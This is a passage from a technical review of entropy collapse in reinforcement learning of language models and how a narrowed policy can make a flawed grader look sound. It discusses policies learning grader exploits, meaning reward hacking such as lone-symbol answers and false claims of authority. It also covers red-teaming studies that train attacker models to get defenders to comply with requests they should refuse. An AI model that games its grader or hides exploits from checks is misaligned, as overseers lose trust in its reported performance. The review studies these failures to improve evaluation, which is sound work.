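The covariance is positive when the largest logit increases go to options that were already likely, and entropy then falls. Cui and colleagues adapted this step from a derivation by Jiacai Liu. They then worked out the logit changes themselves. Under an ordinary policy-gradient update, Δzᵢ = η pᵢ Aᵢ, where η is the learning rate and Aᵢ is the option's advantage, so

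ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, p × A)

The extra factor of p appears because a policy learns about an option only when it samples that option. The natural policy gradient variant removes this factor, leaving only the covariance between log p and the advantage.

The table below applies the formula to a policy with three strategies. Grader 1 accepts the most common strategy twice as often as the others, and grader 2 does the same for the rarest. The advantage here is a strategy's acceptance rate minus the policy's overall acceptance rate, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the learning rate is 1.

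| Strategy | Probability before | Grader 1 accepts | Advantage | Probability after | Grader 2 accepts | Advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 80% | +0.12 | 72.9% | 40% | −0.02 | 69.7% |
| Y | 25% | 40% | −0.28 | 22.3% | 40% | −0.02 | 25.1% |
| Z | 5% | 40% | −0.28 | 4.7% | 80% | +0.38 | 5.1% |

With grader 1, the overall acceptance rate is 68%, so X has an advantage of 0.12 and its logit rises by 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. The logits of Y and Z fall by 0.07 and 0.014. The covariance is 0.036, and the entropy drops from 0.746 to 0.709, close to what the formula predicts. With grader 2, the covariance is −0.005 and the entropy rises to 0.751.

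The two effects differ in size by a factor of about seven. Strategy Z has a much larger advantage under grader 2 than X has under grader 1, but the policy samples Z so rarely that one step adds only 0.15 percentage points to its probability, compared with 2.9 points for X. If training against grader 2 continued, entropy would keep rising until the strategies' probabilities were more even, then fall toward zero as Z came to hold nearly all the probability. A policy learning a rare exploit can therefore appear to become more varied for a while.

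The derivation assumes that each option has its own independent logit, but a neural network shares its parameters among all options. Cui and colleagues checked the result on Qwen2.5-7B by treating each complete answer as one option. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the entropy loss curve. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's high-probability answers are usually correct, so a policy narrows fastest on problems it can already solve.

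Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained one policy only on tokens with zero or positive advantage and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first policy and 0.88 in the second. Under ordinary GRPO, entropy ended between 0.018 and 0.118, depending on how many times training reused each batch. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from reinforcing successes, and penalizing failures counteracts it.

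A small share of tokens has an outsized effect. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

### How rare strategies disappear

The formula describes the average update, but a real policy learns from a few samples. If a strategy has a probability of 0.01 on some prompt, a group of eight outputs has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of missing it. The grader then has no output of that kind to score. Raising the group size to 64 still leaves a 53% chance of missing it.

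A strategy that works on any prompt, such as answering with a lone "{", has better odds. A full step of 256 outputs would contain at least one example 92% of the time, and what the policy learns on one prompt can carry over to others. A strategy that suits only one problem can appear again only when that problem comes up. But at a probability of 0.0001, where family A ended up in the first section's example, even a general strategy appears only about once every 39 steps.

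A strategy can lose probability even when no output in the group uses it. Suppose the policy in the table writes six outputs with strategy X, two with Y and none with Z, and the grader accepts only the X outputs. GRPO gives each X output an advantage of 0.54 and each Y output −1.62. The logit of X rises, the logit of Y falls by the same amount, and the logit of Z does not change. Because X started with much more probability than Y, it gains more than Y loses, and Z must shrink to keep the total at 100%. With a learning rate of 0.1, Z falls from 5% to 4.9%.

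If the grader had instead accepted the two Y outputs and rejected the six X outputs, Z would have risen to 5.1%. Jin and colleagues derive the same rule for tokens. A positive advantage lowers the probability of every token the policy did not choose at that position, and a negative advantage raises it. Likely strategies also tend to succeed, at least on problems the policy can solve, so rare strategies lose probability more often than they gain it.

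Chance can also narrow a policy, even when the grader accepts every strategy equally often. Chance still decides which outputs succeed in a particular group, so the strategies' probabilities drift. A strategy whose probability drifts close to zero tends to stay there because the policy hardly ever samples it.

Hard prompts offer some protection against this narrowing. A large advantage let exploits take hold on the hard mathematics problems, and it can also keep an unusual honest method from disappearing.

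### Clipping and groups with equal rewards

Many implementations of GRPO update the policy several times on each batch of outputs, and use clipping to limit how far the policy moves on old data. With clipping, the update stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled passes a limit. The limit is usually 1.2 for tokens with positive advantage and 0.8 for tokens with negative advantage.

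The limits are relative, so they are much tighter for rare tokens in absolute terms. A token at 1% probability reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while one at 80% reaches it at 96%. Jin and colleagues varied the limits and recorded the model's entropy at the end of training. Before training, it was about 0.37.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | about 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
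| 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.047 |
| none | none | 0.067 |

Raising the upper limit slightly was enough to prevent the collapse. Xu and colleagues explain this with estimates of how each clipped update would have affected entropy. Most updates clipped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, while most clipped at the lower limit would have lowered it. The standard upper limit therefore removes many of the updates that would keep a policy varied.

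Clipping makes the narrowing worse but is not its root cause. Entropy still collapsed when Jin and colleagues removed clipping, and when Xu and colleagues ran a version of GRPO with a single update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1.

The training data also affect how much entropy a policy loses. Jin and colleagues' policy ended at an entropy of 0.118 when trained on about 17,000 problems and below 0.03 when trained on 616. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was similar in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

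A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group whose outputs all receive the same reward, and such groups become more common as the policy improves. If the grader accepts half of the policy's outputs, over 99% of groups of eight contain both accepted and rejected outputs. At an acceptance rate of 95%, only 34% do, and at 99%, only 8%. At these higher rates, most groups neither narrow the policy further nor restore any diversity it has lost.

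The few remaining mixed groups mostly contain seven accepted outputs, which get an advantage of about 0.35 each, and one rejected output, which gets about −2.5. If the rejected output was an unusual attempt, the policy learns to avoid such attempts. But if the grader accepts an unusual attempt alongside seven routine ones, the attempt gets no extra reward. Under a pass/fail grader, a policy that nearly always succeeds can therefore lose variety when unusual attempts fail, but it doesn't gain any when they succeed. Likewise, an exploit accepted alongside seven honest answers will not spread, so a developer would have to inspect individual outputs to find it.

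Groups can also be uniform because every output fails. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy whose accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its outputs ran up to the length limit, and almost none gave a final answer in the required format. During this period most updates carried no information from differences in reward, so little could restore the policy's accuracy. This run would also have shown few accepted exploits, because the policy produced almost no answers that a grader could accept.

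### Rising entropy and justified convergence

Entropy can rise, rather than fall, when a run goes wrong. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward dropped by more than half within 50 steps and stayed low. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on question answering and mathematics, and entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

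The researchers then estimated how each token's update would change the entropy and filtered out some of the updates. When they removed those that would have raised entropy most, training remained stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also removed those that would have lowered entropy most, every run collapsed earlier than it had with no filter. They had deliberately chosen settings prone to collapse, so the results explain how such runs fail but not how often.

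*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. If the outputs in a group are similar, an update that makes one less likely makes the others less likely too. When the failures in the group affect the update more than the successes do, the probability of every sampled output can fall, including the correct ones. The probability they lose goes to outputs outside the group, which may well be incoherent. A rise in entropy therefore does not prove that a policy has recovered its lost strategies.

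Developers often want entropy to fall. If one answer or method is best, a well-trained policy should settle on it. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that searches the web for up to 75 turns. They count a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it persists while the reward stops improving. When this happens, they go back to an earlier version of the policy and resume training with more encouragement to explore.

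That rule makes sense for finding runs that could still improve, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether the grader is sound. The reward also levels off once a policy has solved its task, or once an exploit earns full marks on every prompt. A grader's flaws stay hidden whether the policy converges for good reasons or too early, because either way it does not produce the outputs that would reveal them.

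A policy can narrow and still perform well, but narrowing is not always necessary for good performance. One method in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its two policies, which differed in size, solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its original level with an adjustable entropy bonus, and accuracy also rose.

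All these mechanisms work without any intention by the policy, although a sufficiently capable policy could in principle also narrow its exploration on purpose.

### Collapse onto an exploit or onto safe outputs

The covariance formula contains probabilities and advantages but has no term for correctness. If X in the example is an honest method, and Y and Z are exploits, training against grader 1 makes X dominant. At the start, 12% of all outputs are exploits that the grader accepts. This share falls toward zero as training continues, although the grader would still accept either exploit 40% of the time.

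If X is an exploit, the probabilities and the entropy change in the same way, but the share of accepted exploits climbs toward 80%. Anyone who checks a few outputs will then see that the grader is flawed. A policy that answers mathematics problems with single symbols, as in Huang and colleagues' work, would be hard to miss.

When a policy collapses onto an exploit, it exposes one flaw in the grader but hides others, as happened when claims of authority displaced the unsupported explanations. If it instead collapses onto outputs that the grader handles well, it exposes no flaws. The planted phrases that faded during training in Egashira and colleagues' experiments are a small-scale example of this second case.

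After a repair, a collapse onto an exploit can become a collapse onto an honest method, which hides the grader's remaining flaws. Suppose a developer notices X, changes the grader to reject it, and continues training the same policy. By then, the policy may have almost stopped producing Y and Z. If it finds an honest method before it rediscovers either exploit, the repaired grader will look sound even though two of its three flaws remain. Lyu and colleagues restarted training for each simulated repair, so their policies still had all the seeded patterns available. Their experiments may therefore understate how safe a grader can look after a mid-run repair.

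### An attacker trained against a defender

Two studies by Tava tracked a policy's diversity in detail as it trained against an opponent. The setting was red teaming, in which an attacker tries to get another model to comply with requests it should refuse. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. A third model, frozen during training, judged whether each attack succeeded. GRPO updated the attacker, with success as the only reward.

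Tava measured variety by converting each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Tava then divided the average distance between attacks written for the same request by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacker's output is as varied as it was before training.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker and a defender trained together for 12 rounds, each with two attacker updates and one defender update. The three runs ended with 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the initial spread. Meanwhile, the share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% to 85% in one run, from zero to 58% in another and from zero to 77% in the third. The earlier AdvGRPO study also reported a loss of variety.

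In two runs, the spread rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before it fell. After four rounds, one run was still at 1.08. A developer who checked only then could have concluded that training was preserving or even increasing variety.

Part of the measured decline occurred because attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have embeddings that lie closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller but still clear loss. Tava also decided to stop after seeing the spread fall below a chosen threshold in all three runs, so the reported certainty is somewhat overstated. Tava had no comparison run against a defender that never changed, and so could not show whether co-training caused the narrowing.

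*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added that comparison. One attacker trained with a defender that kept learning, another with a frozen defender, and a third with a learning defender but at half the learning rate. Each attacker trained for 24 iterations and was updated once per iteration. Success in the table is the share of all test attacks that worked against the untrained defender.

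| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

By iteration 12, the attacker facing the frozen defender had lost half its spread, while the co-trained attacker had lost only about a tenth. By iteration 24, the two had narrowed by almost the same amount. Training against a learning defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Faster learning against the frozen defender does not fully explain the difference. At checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the spread averaged 0.93 with the learning defender and 0.68 with the frozen one, though there were very few such checkpoints.

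The size of the delay is much less certain, because each arm had only one run and all three used the same random seed. The first two arms had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but their spreads already differed by 0.16 by then. Tava puts the delay at about six iterations, since the spread first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with the learning one. But the three co-trained runs in the earlier study fell below that threshold at updates 10, 11 and 12, hardly later than the frozen arm.

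The comparison at iteration 12 is more reliable. The four co-trained runs had spreads of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89 at that point, all well above 0.496. A learning defender probably slows the loss of variety, but the new co-trained run was the most favorable of the four and exaggerates the effect.

### Six possible causes of the narrowing

Tava considered six explanations. One was that the defender learned to refuse familiar attacks, leaving the attacker with fewer that still worked. This was not a necessary cause, because the attacker also narrowed in the arm with a frozen defender. However, each defender update was only about 12 optimizer steps, so a stronger defender might have a different effect.

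Another possible cause was the selection of training data. Each update used at most 512 attacks, which the program drew at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 attacks with nonzero advantages. An unlucky draw could have left out the more unusual attacks, but the selected attacks had 98% to 101% of the spread of all valid attacks for the same requests, so Tava ruled out this cause.

A few very large updates cannot be the main cause of the attacker's narrowing, because the attacker with half the learning rate made only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread. The frozen arm had the largest early jumps, though, which may have given it a head start. This is one more reason for caution about the main comparison.

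The decline in spread could be an artifact of the measure. Length again explained part of it. Adjusted for length, the spreads at iteration 24 were 0.68 with the learning defender, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 at half rate. Tava used only one embedding model. A simple comparison of wording showed no similar decline, but it was not very informative because attacks on the same request shared so few phrases from the start.

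Two complementary explanations remained. The first is that some attacks had a persistent edge. In every arm, an attack that most resembled a successful one from the previous iteration was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. The second is that successful attacks had less spread than attacks in general, in all 72 updates of the earlier study and throughout the new runs, so an algorithm that reinforces only success would pull the attacker toward a narrower set. This resembles the covariance account, since attacks with an edge have a higher advantage and the updates make them more probable.

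Tava did not test that last link directly, which would have required measuring the probability of the same attacks before and after an update. There is also some evidence against it from the three earlier runs, where attack types that were overrepresented among the successes were hardly more likely than others to become more common in the next iteration. Attack types may be too broad to show the effect, because in one of those runs the mix of types became more even while the attacks within each type grew more alike. The source of the edge is also unknown, and could be the defender, the attacks or the judge's preferences.

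### When the opponent is a grader

An attacker's reward depends on both the defender and the judge, so the two together act as a grader, and updating the defender is like repairing that grader. But if the judge is right, every successful attack is evidence of a flaw. The attacker cannot earn its reward honestly, so it cannot collapse onto harmless outputs. In all of Tava's runs, the policy collapsed onto exploits, and the success rate kept the defender's weakness visible. The runs show that a policy can narrow while its opponent learns, but they do not show how often a policy narrows onto honest work and leaves a flawed grader looking sound.

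Corrections also come from a different source. In Tava, a fixed judge gave the defender feedback on which attacks had worked. A grader that approves a wrong answer cannot identify its own mistake, so the correct verdict has to come from elsewhere, such as a reference answer, a stronger model or a person. Mistaken repairs can make a defender refuse harmless requests, which Tava checked for separately, but in a grader they can lead to correct answers going unrewarded, which can discourage honest strategies.

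The defenders also show that a repair may cover little more than the failures a narrow policy has already produced. In the last few rounds, they had learned to favor refusal in practically all of their most recent training examples, yet between 57% and 65% of new training attacks in the co-trained arm still succeeded.

Studies that train graders against policies give only limited evidence on whether outputs narrow in the same way. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) presents Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find poor outputs that a reward model scores highly and then retrains the reward model on them. *Cooper* (Hong et al., 2025) updates a policy and its reward model together. The main results of both papers concern resistance to reward hacking and the trained policy's performance, and do not measure how varied the outputs were.

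In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (ICLR 2026), Wu and colleagues measured the diversity of a policy that adds chords to a melody as someone plays it. Training for harmonic coherence alone tends to produce repetitive chords, so they added a second grader that learns to distinguish the policy's music from real examples, and they rewarded the policy when this grader could not tell the two apart. This increased diversity. Tava's attackers also faced a learning opponent but lost variety. Their reward depended only on success, while the music policy was also rewarded for resembling a varied collection of human music, which gave it an incentive to stay varied.

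## Measures of entropy and diversity, and what raising them achieves

If a narrow policy can make a flawed grader look sound, a developer needs to know how narrow the policy is. The usual measures of variety are based on tokens, phrases or overall meaning, but the number of strategy families the policy uses is what matters when assessing the grader. Several training methods can raise these measures, but it is much less clear that they bring back lost strategies.

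### Token entropy

The studies in the previous section mostly tracked token entropy, the average entropy of the policy's choice of next token. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely options, so an average of 1 nat corresponds to about 2.7 options per token.

Average token entropy gives every position equal weight, although some positions matter far more than others. An even choice between two synonyms adds as much to the average as an even choice between two methods. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that most tokens in a mathematical solution have low entropy, and that the few with high entropy include words such as "Once" and "Then", which influence where the reasoning goes next.

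If every output belongs to exactly one strategy family, the entropy of whole outputs splits into two parts:

H(output) = H(strategy) + H(wording within a strategy)

The token entropies along an output add up, on average, to the total on the left-hand side. Token entropy therefore reflects only this total, which can rise when only the wording becomes more varied.

A fall in token entropy is still a useful warning that a model's responses may be becoming less diverse. Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between entropy and response diversity during training on mathematics. The correlation does not show that adding entropy would restore a lost strategy.

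### Measures that compare whole outputs

Other measures need several outputs for the same prompt. Self-BLEU compares their phrases. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's phrases also occur in a set of reference texts:

BLEU = b × exp(¼ Σ log pₙ), with n from 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-word phrases that occur in the references, and b is a penalty for short texts. Self-BLEU scores each output with the other outputs as its references, then averages the scores. A high value means the outputs repeat one another, although some papers report 1 minus the score so that higher means more varied. A policy can be scored as very varied when it only paraphrases a single strategy.

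Embeddings reduce this problem because paraphrases tend to have similar ones. For N outputs with embeddings e₁ to e_N, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs

Tava's measure of spread is based on this kind of average. D's weakness is that a few distant clusters can score as high as many distinct outputs. Eight outputs with unrelated embeddings have a mean distance of 1, while eight outputs in two tight groups of four, with the two groups' embeddings pointing in opposite directions, have one of 1.14.

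In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) saw a milder version of this when they rewarded a model for mean pairwise distance. They asked it 100 times to recommend a city to visit. It recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, and named only two other cities.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates the number of distinct items in a sample. It starts with a table K of similarities between all pairs of outputs, in which every output has a similarity of 1 to itself. As *VendiRL* (2025) sets out, the similarity function must be positive semidefinite, which ensures that the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n are never negative. They add up to 1, so they have an entropy like that of probabilities:

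Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Eight identical outputs score 1, and eight completely dissimilar ones score 8. Two groups of four score 2 if the outputs are identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation required grows with the cube of the number of outputs. This hardly matters for eight outputs but does for tens of thousands.

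The score depends entirely on the similarity function, so if that function responds to topic or tone, the score counts topics or tones. The score also gives little weight to rare items. If 99 of 100 outputs are identical and the other uses a completely different strategy, the score is only 1.06, even though that one output could be the only one that reveals a flaw.

### Entropy over strategy families

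The most relevant measure for testing a grader requires someone to label each output with its strategy family. If P(C) is the share of outputs in family C, then

H(strategy) = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

and e raised to this entropy is the effective number of families. With cities in place of strategies, the model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for pairwise distance recommended four cities, but effectively 3.0. A model trained only for quality named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times, an effective 1.1. A third model, with a different diversity reward, named 11 cities. Its effective number was only 4.6, because seven of them appeared just once.

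Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, use the same formula for what they call semantic entropy. They sample several responses to a problem, group those with the same final answer, and add up the probabilities in each group. They then rescale the totals to sum to 1 and compute the entropy. This grouping suits their purpose of sorting problems by difficulty, but it would not work for testing a grader. It would put a careful proof and an unsupported guess in the same group if they reached the same answer, and would separate two responses that appeal to the same false authority if they gave different wrong answers.

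Grouping by strategy can also miss diversity, because the result depends on the list of families. A labeler may put a new kind of exploit under an existing label or in a catch-all category, where it adds little or nothing to the entropy. Labeling also takes work, and a language model that does it can make mistakes. Even a perfect labeler cannot count strategies that are missing from the sample, but estimates of missing mass address this problem.

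### Two policies with the same token entropy

An example shows how far token entropy and strategy entropy can diverge. The three families from the first section have false-positive rates of 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.05 for C. Two policies write only wrong answers, each 20 tokens long. One policy always uses family C but chooses at random among three wordings. The other chooses at random among A, B and C, with a fixed wording for each.

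In both policies, the first token determines which of three texts follows. That token has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats, and the other 19 have none, so the average is 0.055 nats per token for both. The table shows what the grader would receive in 300 outputs.

| | Policy that varies its wording | Policy that varies its strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Effective number of texts | 3 | 3 |
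| Effective number of strategy families | 1 | 3 |
| Expected exploits from A | 0 | 60 |
| Expected exploits from B | 0 | 90 |
| Expected exploits from C | 15 | 5 |

The grader rejects 95% of wrong answers from the policy that varies its wording, and so seems fairly reliable, but it accepts more than half of those from the policy that varies its strategy. Self-BLEU could wrongly rate the first policy as more diverse if its three wordings of C shared few phrases and the second policy used one template for all its strategies.

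Varied wording has some value because a judge can treat two strings from the same family very differently, as Lyu and colleagues found. Three wordings therefore test family C more thoroughly than one, but they provide no information about families A or B.

### Raising an attacker's entropy

The AdvGRPO study, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing this distinction in a real training run. The researchers trained three red-teaming attackers from Qwen2.5-14B against a fixed defender, GPT-4.1, for 200 steps each, and varied only how they controlled entropy.

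One attacker had no entropy control. Another had an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy to the training objective. The third used OPEFO, which Xu and colleagues developed to balance updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
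| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The entropy bonus raised the effective number of options per token from about 2.8 to 5.0. Wording became clearly more varied, but the embedding distance rose by only 0.04. For eight outputs, an increase in mean distance from 0.30 to 0.34 raises the maximum possible Vendi score from about 3.0 to about 3.3. The bonus also lowered attack success by about ten percentage points.

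The researchers read samples of the attacks and found the same narrow strategies. The attacker with the bonus had mostly changed the surface of its attacks, and the one with OPEFO barely differed from the one with no control. OPEFO had little to correct because the updates that raised entropy and those that lowered it were already nearly balanced.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the reward, because GRPO reinforces any approach that works reliably and does not reward the attacker for finding others. The entropy bonus mostly affected wording rather than strategy, even though the researchers applied it only to the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the strategy to be decided.

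The comparison covers one attacker per method, without repeated runs. It omits the untrained attacker, so the figures do not show how much of the lost variety the bonus recovered. The researchers judged the strategies by reading samples and did not report entropy over labeled families, which would have tested their conclusion most directly. The result still shows that a large rise in token entropy can leave strategies almost unchanged.

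The same study suggests that training against narrow attacks can leave a defender vulnerable to other attacks. Co-training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced the success of HarmBench attacks on a smaller model from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the success of jailbreak prompts collected online fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. AdvGame, a rival method, matched the HarmBench result and reduced the success of the online prompts to 10.3%. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have thought the two defenders equally robust. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow strategies caused the gap, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

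### How an entropy bonus works and why it can backfire

In its basic form, an entropy bonus changes the training objective to

J = J₀ + β × (average token entropy)

where J₀ is the ordinary objective and β sets the strength of the bonus. At each update, the reward pushes the policy toward outputs that succeeded, while the bonus pushes every token's distribution toward evenness. The policy settles where the two balance, if they balance at all.

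Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without trouble when β was 0.001, but when β was 0.005, the model's entropy exploded by step 40. First-token probabilities were nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the output was largely meaningless.

This happens so easily because the vocabulary is large. Suppose the policy is certain of its next token. Splitting the probability evenly between two sensible tokens would raise the entropy to 0.69 nats. Spreading just 5% of the probability evenly over 100,000 other tokens would raise it to 0.77. The bonus is therefore larger for a little nonsense than for a real alternative. With that 5% spread at every step, a 100-token output would have more than a 99% chance of containing at least one stray token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that each stray token also makes the policy less certain about what follows, so the problem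 compounds.

Adaptive bonuses are meant to avoid this by changing strength as the policy changes. The version that Jin and colleagues used switches off when entropy is above a target and gets stronger the longer entropy stays below it. Bullwinkel and colleagues switched theirs off above 2.0 nats and strengthened it when the attacker was earning little reward. Theirs was still hard to tune, since a maximum strength of 0.10 produced the results in the table, but at 0.15 entropy exploded and the attacks became incoherent.

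Jiang and colleagues propose a more selective bonus, called SIREN. At each position, it computes entropy over only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability. SIREN applies only at the positions with the highest entropy, and steers their average entropy toward its initial level instead of always pushing it up. Taking a vote among several of the model's answers gave an average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks of 54.6% with SIREN, 49.2% with the ordinary bonus and 48.7% with no bonus.

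That is a good reason to use SIREN for mathematics, but ignoring tokens outside the likely set is a drawback when testing a grader. If an exploit starts with an unlikely token, as a lone "{" would in most mathematics answers, the bonus doesn't make that exploit more common.

### Asymmetric clipping

A developer can stop training from removing entropy instead of rewarding entropy directly. One way is asymmetric clipping, which prevented collapse in Jin and colleagues' experiments. It raises only the upper clipping limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, so rare tokens in successful outputs can gain slightly more probability from each batch, and the difference compounds over hundreds of updates.

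Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the upper limit during training. They start it at 1.28 and measure entropy at every iteration. If entropy is below its initial value, they widen the limit's margin above 1 by 5%, without raising the limit past 1.32. If entropy is above its initial value, they narrow the margin by 5%, without lowering the limit past 1.2. This prevents the runaway increases in entropy that a fixed limit of 1.28 caused in some of their runs.

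The effect of clipping can also depend on how the software rounds numbers. Many training programs store log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the measured ratio between new and old probabilities too high on average, so rare tokens reach the upper clipping limit early. In one setting, entropy collapsed despite asymmetric clipping, but rose after the researchers removed the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format. Two teams with the same clipping limits could therefore see opposite trends in entropy.

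A policy may repeat itself even when asymmetric clipping keeps its entropy high. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, used asymmetric clipping to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable while accuracy leveled off. At step 20, the high-entropy tokens included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, the model relied much more on stock words such as "so" and "let", which the researchers interpret as a shift to rigid templates. Word counts are only indirect evidence about strategy, but this loss of variety did not show up in token entropy.

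### Changing the advantages

Some methods preserve entropy by changing how much each token gains from a success or loses from a failure. In REPO, Petrenko and colleagues replace the usual advantage A with

A′ = A − βL

where L is the log-probability of the chosen token minus the average log-probability at that position. L is negative for unusually unlikely tokens, so with a positive β their advantage rises, while that of very likely tokens falls.

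One version sets β to ζ|A|, where ζ is a small adjustable number. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%, the average log-probability at its position is −0.5, and ζ is at its maximum of 0.05. Then L is about −4.1. If the output succeeds, the token gets about 20% more advantage than usual, and if it fails, the token gets about 20% less penalty. After each iteration, the program doubles ζ if entropy is below its initial level and halves ζ if entropy is above that level. If ζ gets very small, its sign flips, so the method can also push entropy down.

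With ordinary GRPO, the models lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while REPO held it steady. Models trained with GRPO on competition mathematics then did poorly at learning tool use, and the same happened in the opposite order. Models trained with REPO kept exploring and learned much more on the second task. This is evidence that preserved entropy includes some useful behavior as well as variation in wording. But another version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus, and neither formula distinguishes a new strategy from a new phrase.

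Wu and colleagues instead change the baseline, which in GRPO is the group's average reward. With a pass/fail grader, their method compares the share of accepted outputs in each group with a threshold, such as 60%. If the share is at or below the threshold, the baseline is 0, so accepted outputs become more likely and rejected ones have no effect. If it is above, the baseline is 1, so rejected outputs become less likely and accepted ones have no effect. They prove that, to a first approximation, this limits how much entropy rises on hard prompts and how much it falls on easy ones.

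The researchers do not discuss how the rule affects exploits. An exploit on an easy prompt earns nothing, even when the grader accepts it. On a hard prompt where one output in eight passes, an accepted exploit gets about 14% more advantage than under GRPO. The method would therefore concentrate exploitation even more on hard prompts, where Lyu and colleagues found all of it.

### Rewards for semantic diversity

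Since reward drives the narrowing, a more direct remedy is to reward variety itself. Chen and colleagues do this with a method called DQO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of k responses, and a separate model turns each into an embedding of length 1. DQO computes the similarity matrix L of the group and adds

α log det(L + I)

to the objective, where α sets the strength of the term and I is the identity matrix. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in many different directions, and smaller when they form clusters.

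Each response is credited only with what it adds to the group, measured as the log of the ratio of the determinant with it to the determinant without it. Suppose three of four responses are identical and the fourth is completely unrelated to them. The fourth earns 0.69α and each copy earns 0.29α, so GRPO would favor the fourth if all four were equally good.

This was the reward that produced 11 cities. On grade-school mathematics, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changed. In a small study covering 18 prompts from four tasks, people judged the DQO responses more varied on 17 prompts and were evenly split on the other. However, reducing the weight of the identity matrix to a tenth made the diversity term much stronger, and the quality score on an instruction-following task fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

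A policy can also exploit a reward for diversity. When Chen and colleagues combined DQO with a reward that checked only the final answer, the policy learned to solve the problem correctly and then add irrelevant text, such as an unrelated mathematics problem. The correct answer earned the main reward, and the extra text changed the response's embedding, which earned the diversity reward. When the researchers scaled the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt, the policy added text superficially related to the prompt.

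The problem went away when a reward model scored the whole response. That fix does not help a developer who wants to test a final-answer checker, because it replaces the checker. The episode also shows that embedding distance can rise a great deal while every solution uses the same method, so it is a poor measure of diversity for a policy rewarded for raising it.

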